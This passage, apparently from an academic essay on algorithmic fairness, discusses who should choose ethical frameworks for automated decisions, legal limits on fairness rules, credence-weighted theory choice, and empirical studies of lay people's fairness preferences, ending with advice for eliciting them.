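Defenders of user choice can reply that officials already differ in their judgements and that software would at least record which framework each one used. The agency could then see how often the choice of caseworker changes the result. This is a good reason to record officials' views, but an agency that knows about the differences has a reason to remove them. Differences between places are easier to justify. Two cities could adopt different rules because their residents elected different councils, and each could still treat its own jobseekers alike.

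### What the name of a theory leaves open

Choosing a theory by name still leaves a lot undecided. A prioritarian bank may pick any of three lending rules, depending on the weight k. A desert theorist must name a desert base, and a sufficientarian must set a threshold.

Even at the knob's impartial setting, utilitarianism and maximin can require different actions. Contissa and colleagues describe a car that will either drive on, with a 90% chance of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 60% chance of killing each of three passers-by. A utilitarian car drives on, because 0.9 expected deaths are fewer than 1.8. A car that follows maximin swerves, because this lowers the highest risk to any individual from 90% to 60%. Contissa and colleagues find the maximin result counterintuitive. Someone who didn't know which of the four people they would be would face a 45% risk of death if the car swerved,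 and about 23% if it drove on. The passenger is safe either way, so turning the knob has no effect, and the designers have to choose between the two theories.

Designers also decide what users can express. The robot's six considerations don't include how long people have waited, so a user who cares about this can't express that preference. Reichert and colleagues admit that designers may build in their own ethics without realising it, and recommend involving ethicists and users.

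However, users don't have to choose a framework by name. The bank could show its managers the four pairs of utilities from the earlier example and ask which they prefer. This may suit people better, since only six of the 26 lay participants in *I think this is fair* (2025) used the same choice of metric for every feature they considered. The managers would still have to explain their choice to people who prefer another pair.

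### Choosing the theory for its answer

An official who can switch frameworks can look for one that favours a friend, and an organisation can look for one that makes its system seem fair. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) tests people's understanding of a dashboard on which the same results score 91% or 74% for fairness, depending on the preset weights the user selects. Organisations may well be tempted by the higher score, since the interviews in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) suggest that developers often put functional features before fairness.

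Rautenbach and Keet call frequent switching "moral chameleonism". Their software doesn't let users change a theory while it is running, and they recommend making changes difficult at other times too.

A user can honestly change a principle after seeing its results. Philosophers often test principles against cases, and someone who learns that statistical parity is driving borrowers into debt should reconsider it. A useful test of honesty is whether the user would keep the new principle in cases where it works against them. Institutions can encourage this consistency by requiring users to choose before they see the applicants, delaying any change until the next round of decisions, and publishing the results under every preset.

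### What the law rules out

Lawmakers and courts have already removed some options. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, so a bank that set separate thresholds for men and women would normally break the law, even if it did so to equalise error rates. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores or cutoffs on employment tests by race or sex. An employer therefore can't rank applicants' test scores within their racial group, as Roemer's method might require.

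US employment law also lets people challenge neutral rules that have unequal effects and that the employer can't justify. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but the order didn't repeal the statute, so individuals can still sue under it.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 1995 that public employers may not automatically prefer women to equally qualified men. In 2011 it ended an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums. An EU insurer therefore can't base premiums on sex, even if it thinks everyone should pay for their own statistical risk. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes many systems for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk and requires providers to examine their data for bias. It doesn't prescribe a fairness metric, so organisations still have a lot of choice.

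Germany has gone furthest in regulating self-driving cars. Bracanović quotes a government ethics commission's view that "human lives must not be 'offset' against each other", which seems to rule out some results of the knob's impartial setting. A 2021 act forbids these cars to weigh lives by personal characteristics, though it isn't obvious whether being a passenger counts as one. In *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Kirchmair (2023) calls the act's approach "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas. Contissa and colleagues think the manufacturer should be liable as well as the passenger if a knob allows an illegal setting, a point they take from Lin's *Here's a Terrible Idea* (2014).

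### Public choice, limited choice or no choice

If individual users shouldn't choose the ethical framework, the public could. Bracanović objects that a compulsory setting takes a moral decision away from the person involved, and that a majority can be wrong, as it can about capital punishment. Both points are true, but an employment agency has to use some rule, and its caseworkers and software suppliers can be wrong too. The advantage of a public decision is that people can debate it beforehand and reverse it later. It works less well when the majority can push the burdens onto a minority, so individuals need legal protections.

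Bracanović would prefer cars with no ethics settings, meaning no programmed rules for choosing one life over another. That may work for cars, which rarely face such choices, but a bank with more applicants than it can fund has to choose among them, and any method, even a lottery, favours some theory of justice. Dignum also mentions designing the surroundings so that the dilemma never arises. For the employment agency, this could mean paying for a second training place.

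A compromise is to let users choose within limits. Contissa and colleagues want each legal system to decide how selfish a knob setting may be. If x is 0.95, the car will drive on and kill a pedestrian rather than swerve and expose its passenger to a 10% risk, because 0.05 × 1 is less than 0.95 × 0.1. If the law capped x at 0.9, the car would swerve, because the weighted risk would be 0.10 for driving on and 0.09 for swerving. A bank's board could likewise let managers choose between (7, 5) and (5.4, 5.2) but exclude (10, 3) as too unequal and (4, 4) as worse for both groups than either permitted rule. Whoever sets the limits makes much of the moral choice, so the public has a stronger claim to a say in them than in each manager's decision.

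### Weighing theories by credence

People who are unsure which moral theory is right may not want to commit to one. *Choosing how to discriminate* (Loi and Christen, 2021) proposes a method for insurers. According to *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, the method scores each algorithm on six moral principles (three about discrimination, plus utilitarianism, prioritarianism and egalitarianism). The insurer multiplies each score by its credence in that principle (how likely it thinks the principle is to be true) and adds up the results.

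A smaller version with the bank's four rules shows how this works. Suppose the managers are unsure whether to maximise total utility or the worse-off group's utility. These quantities have different ranges, so the managers rescale each one to run from 0 for the worst rule to 100 for the best:

| Rule | Total utility | Worse-off group's utility | Result with 50% credence in each | Result with 20% in total, 80% in worse-off |
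|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 3) | 100 | 0 | 50 | 20 |
| (7, 5) | 80 | 91 | 85 | 89 |
| (5.4, 5.2) | 52 | 100 | 76 | 90 |
| (4, 4) | 0 | 45 | 23 | 36 |

With equal credence in both theories, the managers should choose (7, 5). It comes fairly close to the best rule under each theory, though it isn't the best under either. If they have 80% credence in maximin, (5.4, 5.2) is the best choice by a narrow margin.

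The rescaling is hard to justify. It assumes that raising the total from 8 to 13 is exactly as important under utilitarianism as raising the worse-off group from 3 to 5.2 is under maximin, and neither theory implies this. If the managers skip the rescaling and keep the 20% and 80% credences, (7, 5) wins by 6.4 to 6.28. It also wins, by 84 to 80, if they rescale after removing (4, 4) from the list. So an option that nobody would choose can determine which of the others wins. Philosophers haven't agreed on how to compare value across moral theories, which they call the problem of intertheoretic value comparison.

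The managers could avoid such comparisons, but each way of doing so has a drawback. They could follow whichever theory they find most likely, but a credence of 51% would then count for as much as certainty. They could use only each theory's ranking of the options, but the small step from 5 to 5.2 would then count the same as any other step in the ranking. Loi and Christen also consider choosing only where the principles agree. Here the principles all rule out (4, 4) but differ on which of the other three options to choose. Some views, such as an absolute ban on deceiving applicants, don't produce scores at all.

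*Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* objects that the method gives no clear guidance on setting the scores or credences. It adds that choosing between general principles may be harder than deciding whether false positives matter more than false negatives in a particular case. It proposes instead to work out one theory, Rawls's, in detail and choose the metric that most affects the most vulnerable group.

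Managers can also manipulate the result by misreporting their credences. With the rescaled scores, a manager who wants (10, 3) only has to claim more than 82% credence in maximising the total. But (7, 5) wins whenever that credence is between about 25% and 82%, so managers who disagree widely about justice could still accept the same rule. They would have to check that it also wins under other reasonable scales.

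## What people choose when they are asked

An institution that wants the public to have a say in its fairness objective has to find out what people think, and the answers depend a great deal on the method. Researchers have offered people lists of metrics, invited them to write their own criteria, surveyed them about need and merit, and asked them to choose a principle without knowing how it would affect them.

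### Choosing from a list of metrics

Early studies gave conflicting results. According to the summary in *Utility on the brain* (Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald, 2026), people's choices about crime and cancer predictions mostly fitted statistical parity. A slim majority in a bail study preferred equal false positive rates. People judging a tool that screens job applicants thought equality of opportunity and equalised odds were fairer than statistical parity. *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (2024) notes that most of the earlier studies covered one country and had at most a few hundred participants.

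People within a single study also disagree. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025), a crowdsourced study of job matching, sorted participants into five clusters. Two clusters had no particular preference among fairness metrics, and only one tended to prioritise equal selection rates.

Some researchers infer people's preferences from their ratings of a model. *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement* (2024) examined fairness ratings of a model for placing donor kidneys. Equal accuracy best explained the ratings, and equality of opportunity explained almost nothing. But the model showed little bias in accuracy, so someone who rated it as fair for another reason could look like a supporter of equal accuracy. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model also seemed unbiased on calibration, yet calibration had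 almost no weight for age and gender.

For *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues spent nearly two hours with each of 30 people who had no AI training. Participants examined a model that rated loan applicants' credit as good or bad. They chose which features to protect, matched each to a fairness metric or proposed their own, and set the largest deviation from perfect fairness they would accept. The researchers analysed 26 participants, leaving out four who thought fairness meant using the features that show whether someone can afford a loan, a view that couldn't be entered in the software.

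The 26 participants protected about six features each. They most often chose gender and foreign worker status (21 people each), followed by age (20). But 15 people also protected whether an applicant had given a telephone number, a feature no discrimination law covers.

Participants made 128 matches between features and metrics. They chose counterfactual fairness most often, 31 times. In this study, it meant that changing one feature in a person's file should not change the decision. Participants proposed their own metrics 28 times, mostly by combining existing ones. They chose equality of opportunity 20 times and never chose statistical parity. One person used four metrics for four features, including equality of opportunity for foreign workers and conditional statistical parity for gender.

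Many people chose counterfactual fairness to remove the influence of irrelevant features. They seem to have wanted something close to formal equality of opportunity, but the metric provides only part of it because it misses biases that work through proxies for those features.

The limits were strict, averaging between 3% and 6% for the most common matches, while developers often accept 10% or 20%. But each average comes from only three to six people, and 5% doesn't mean the same thing for every metric. Participants also didn't have to give up any accuracy or loans in exchange for strict limits. Such limits may be impossible to check. The test data covered 200 applicants, so a group might have 50 members, and a single decision would then change its approval rate by 2 percentage points.

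### Writing criteria in everyday language

In a later study, *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo and colleagues asked 18 people to start by saying what fairness meant to them. The researchers then explained eight existing metrics as illustrations and helped participants turn their ideas into criteria that a computer could check. The result was 47 criteria:

| Type | Criteria | People | Example |
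|---|---|---|---|
| An existing metric | 15 | 8 | Unskilled workers with good credit are as likely to get a good rating as other people with good credit |
| A combination of metrics | 8 | 6 | Changing an applicant's gender never changes the rating, and men and women get good ratings equally often |
| A new criterion for outcomes | 6 | 5 | Among people with bad credit who want shorter loans, foreign workers are as likely as others to get a good rating |
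| A rule about how the model uses features | 18 | 12 | Gender and age have no weight, and credit history has the most |

The largest category, the rules about features, had no standard metric. Ten banned certain features from the model, and the other eight set or ranked the features' weights. Three of the new outcome criteria limited the share of all creditworthy applicants whom the model wrongly rated as bad, which is a common measure of error but doesn't compare groups of applicants.

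A rule about weights is easy to check in the simple model the researchers used, because each feature has a visible weight, but much harder to check in a complex model. Such a rule also doesn't prevent unequal results when other features stand in for gender. The combined criterion in the table addresses this by also requiring equal ratings, but if women have lower incomes, a model may have to ignore income to satisfy both requirements.

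None of the four types is a rule for helping the worst-off or making sure everyone has enough. But we can't infer from this that people reject such rules, because the eight metrics participants saw before writing their criteria all require some form of equality, and the researchers helped with the wording.

### Whether a framework changes the choice

Kandul and colleagues tested whether people choose differently after considering utility and deservedness, two parts of the four-question framework described earlier. In March 2024, 109 science and technology students in a laboratory at the University of Zurich acted as an employment agency that used a model to allocate job coaching. The model gave places to 88% of white job seekers and 67% of Black job seekers.

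One group of 54 students chose directly from four metrics. The other 55 answered two questions, and their answers determined the metric:

1. Who benefits: everyone who gets coaching, only people who get coaching and then find a job, or everyone about whom the model is right?
2. Should the agency compare all job seekers, or only those who would find a job after coaching?

The paper's totals imply these choices:

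| Metric | Chosen directly | Chosen through the questions | Expected from random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | 19 | 6 | 9 |
| Statistical parity | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| Equality of opportunity | 17 | 31 | 28 |
| Equal share of all job seekers who get coaching and find a job | 4 | 10 | 9 |

Kandul and colleagues emphasise the last row, where support rose from 7% to 18%. They report a z-score of 3.28 for this increase, but the counts give about 1.7, which is below the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance.

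Support for equality of opportunity rose more, from 31% to 56%. But three of the six possible pairs of answers lead to that metric, so people answering at random would end up with it half the time. The researchers' test couldn't distinguish the second group's choices from random ones. The format changed which metrics people ended up with, but the experiment doesn't show that they chose more thoughtfully.

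Answering the questions had no significant effect on how fair people thought the agency's decisions were, but the ratings differed by metric. People who chose equal accuracy, which showed a gap of 5 points between the groups, gave the decisions an average of 4.2 on a seven-point scale. People who chose the metric in the last row, which showed a gap of 23 points, gave an average of 2.5. Everyone judged the same decisions, so an agency might be able to make its decisions look fairer by choosing what to measure. But the students picked their own metrics, so the two sets of students may have differed to begin with.

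### Equality, need and merit in larger surveys

*Fairness of Academic Performance Prediction for the Distribution of Support Measures* (Lünich, Keller and Marcinkowski, 2023) reports a survey of 1,378 students in Germany about a university that predicts students' performance and has limited support to offer. Each student read one of six descriptions, which differed in who made the predictions (staff or an algorithm) and who could sign up for support (everyone, only students predicted to do poorly, or only students predicted to do well).

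Open sign-up averaged about 3.3 on a five-point fairness scale, support based on need about 2.9, and support based on merit about 2.7. Open sign-up scored roughly half a standard deviation higher than need, and its lead over merit was somewhat larger. Ratings did not differ significantly between predictions made by staff and predictions made by an algorithm.

The preference for equality may be weaker than it looks. If 300 students sign up for 100 places, the university still has to choose among them, and the description of open sign-up didn't say how. Students may have liked that nobody was excluded in advance. The sample was large but came from a commercial online panel, and 73% of respondents were women, so it doesn't represent the general public.

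Merit matters more when people divide rewards for work. *From principles to practice* (2025) is a representative survey that didn't concern algorithms. Occupation and dedication to the job had the most influence on how people divided rewards. Need, such as having dependent children, also mattered. People who thought existing incomes too unequal divided the rewards more equally.

Small differences in how a problem is described can change people's answers. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025) cites a 1984 study by Yaari and Bar-Hillel, in which people's preferred division depended on whether the recipients' benefits came from needs, tastes or beliefs. It also cites evidence that people prefer different principles in the abstract than in concrete cases.

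Ambiguous wording is another problem. In *From Awareness to Action* (2026), public health researchers ranked five priorities for a system that makes recommendations. They put recommendations that were "not worse for any income group" first, ahead of equality across groups and urgent need. But "not worse" could mean no worse than for other groups, which is a form of equality, or no worse than before, which is a floor. In the same survey, 84% said they would accept some loss of accuracy for the sake of fairness, but 81% did little or no monitoring of fairness in their own work.

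### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

People may favour whichever principle helps them. To prevent this, Rawls proposed a thought experiment in which people choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will have in society. He expected them to give priority to the worst-off, while the economist John Harsanyi expected them to maximise the overall return.

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant harvested trees in one of four fields, some much denser than others, with help from an AI assistant. Participants chose whether the assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players in the dense fields. Some knew their own field when they chose, and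 others didn't.

In four of the studies, people behind the veil were more likely to help the disadvantaged, with odds ratios from 2.2 to 9.3. An odds ratio of 2.6, as in the second study, would raise the share of people choosing a principle from, say, 40% to about 63%. The 9.3 estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6.

The fifth study replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B", leaving only charts of the results, and found no significant effect of the veil. It had only 235 participants, so it may have missed a real effect. But the result could also mean that the veil works partly through words such as "most disadvantaged", which prompt people to think about fairness.

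Weidinger and colleagues also gave people a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, 66% of people behind the veil kept helping the disadvantaged when this no longer benefited them, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. The researchers see this as evidence that the veil produces more stable choices. Another explanation is that many of those who had known their position may have chosen the principle out of self-interest, and so had a reason to switch. The new round was also hypothetical, so nobody lost money by sticking to a principle.

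These participants had only two principles to choose from. In an older experiment, which *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes, Frohlich and Oppenheimer offered four to 34 groups of five students:

- Maximise the lowest income.
- Maximise the average income.
- Maximise the average, but guarantee a minimum income.
- Maximise the average, but limit inequality.

The students first practised by choosing a principle and drawing an income class at random, with money at stake. Each group then had to agree unanimously on one principle. Weidinger and colleagues report that this line of research found support for combining a floor with maximisation. This is close to sufficientarianism with a rule for choosing among the options that meet the floor. They suggest testing such principles for AI as well.

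The veil doesn't always lead people to favour the worst-off. In *Justice in the Shadow of Self-Interest. An Experiment on Redistributive Behavior*, people divided 105 Polish zlotys among three workers who had decoded one, two and four sheets. The participants didn't yet know how much they would decode themselves. Of 72 people, 42 chose 15, 30 and 60 zlotys, in exact proportion to output. The results may differ because the tree-harvesters got their fields by chance, whereas the decoders seemed to have earned their shares.

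### From preferences to a fairness objective

Even a perfect survey would only show what people prefer, and a majority can prefer something unjust. Luo and colleagues warn that adopting the most popular metrics wouldn't protect anyone from biases that most of society shares. A veil of ignorance can remove self-interest, but it doesn't remove prejudice or mistakes about how other people live. Preferences are better evidence about utility than about justice, and they can reveal objections that designers hadn't considered.

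The studies suggest some practical advice for anyone who asks people about fairness:

1. Start with the situation and let people describe their concerns before showing them any metrics. Ask what each outcome would do to them and who has a claim to the benefit.
2. Show worked cases before naming principles. Use counts, such as "24 of 30 people who would repay", and do the arithmetic. *Effort-aware Fairness* asked people to compare two individuals because many people can't work out group percentages in their heads.
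3. Then describe the principles in plain words, since charts alone may not prompt people to think about fairness. Vary the wording to see whether the answers change. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) also varied the order of its questions at random, which stops one order from influencing everyone's answers.
4. Include floors, priority for the worst-off and rules about how the model uses features, as well as equality. If a series of questions leads to a metric, count how many routes lead to each one.
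5. Show what each choice costs, including lost accuracy and loans, and let people revise it. In the first credit study, 10 of the 26 participants changed their priorities after working with the metrics.
6. Translate each person's answer into a formula, apply it to new cases, and ask whether they accept the verdicts.

For the last step, suppose someone says that people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan in both groups. The obvious formula is equality of opportunity. The organiser could then return to the earlier case in which the bank approves 42 would-be defaulters in group B instead of 14. The formula gives the same result either way, so someone who thinks approving 42 is less fair needs a formula that also includes what happens to defaulters.
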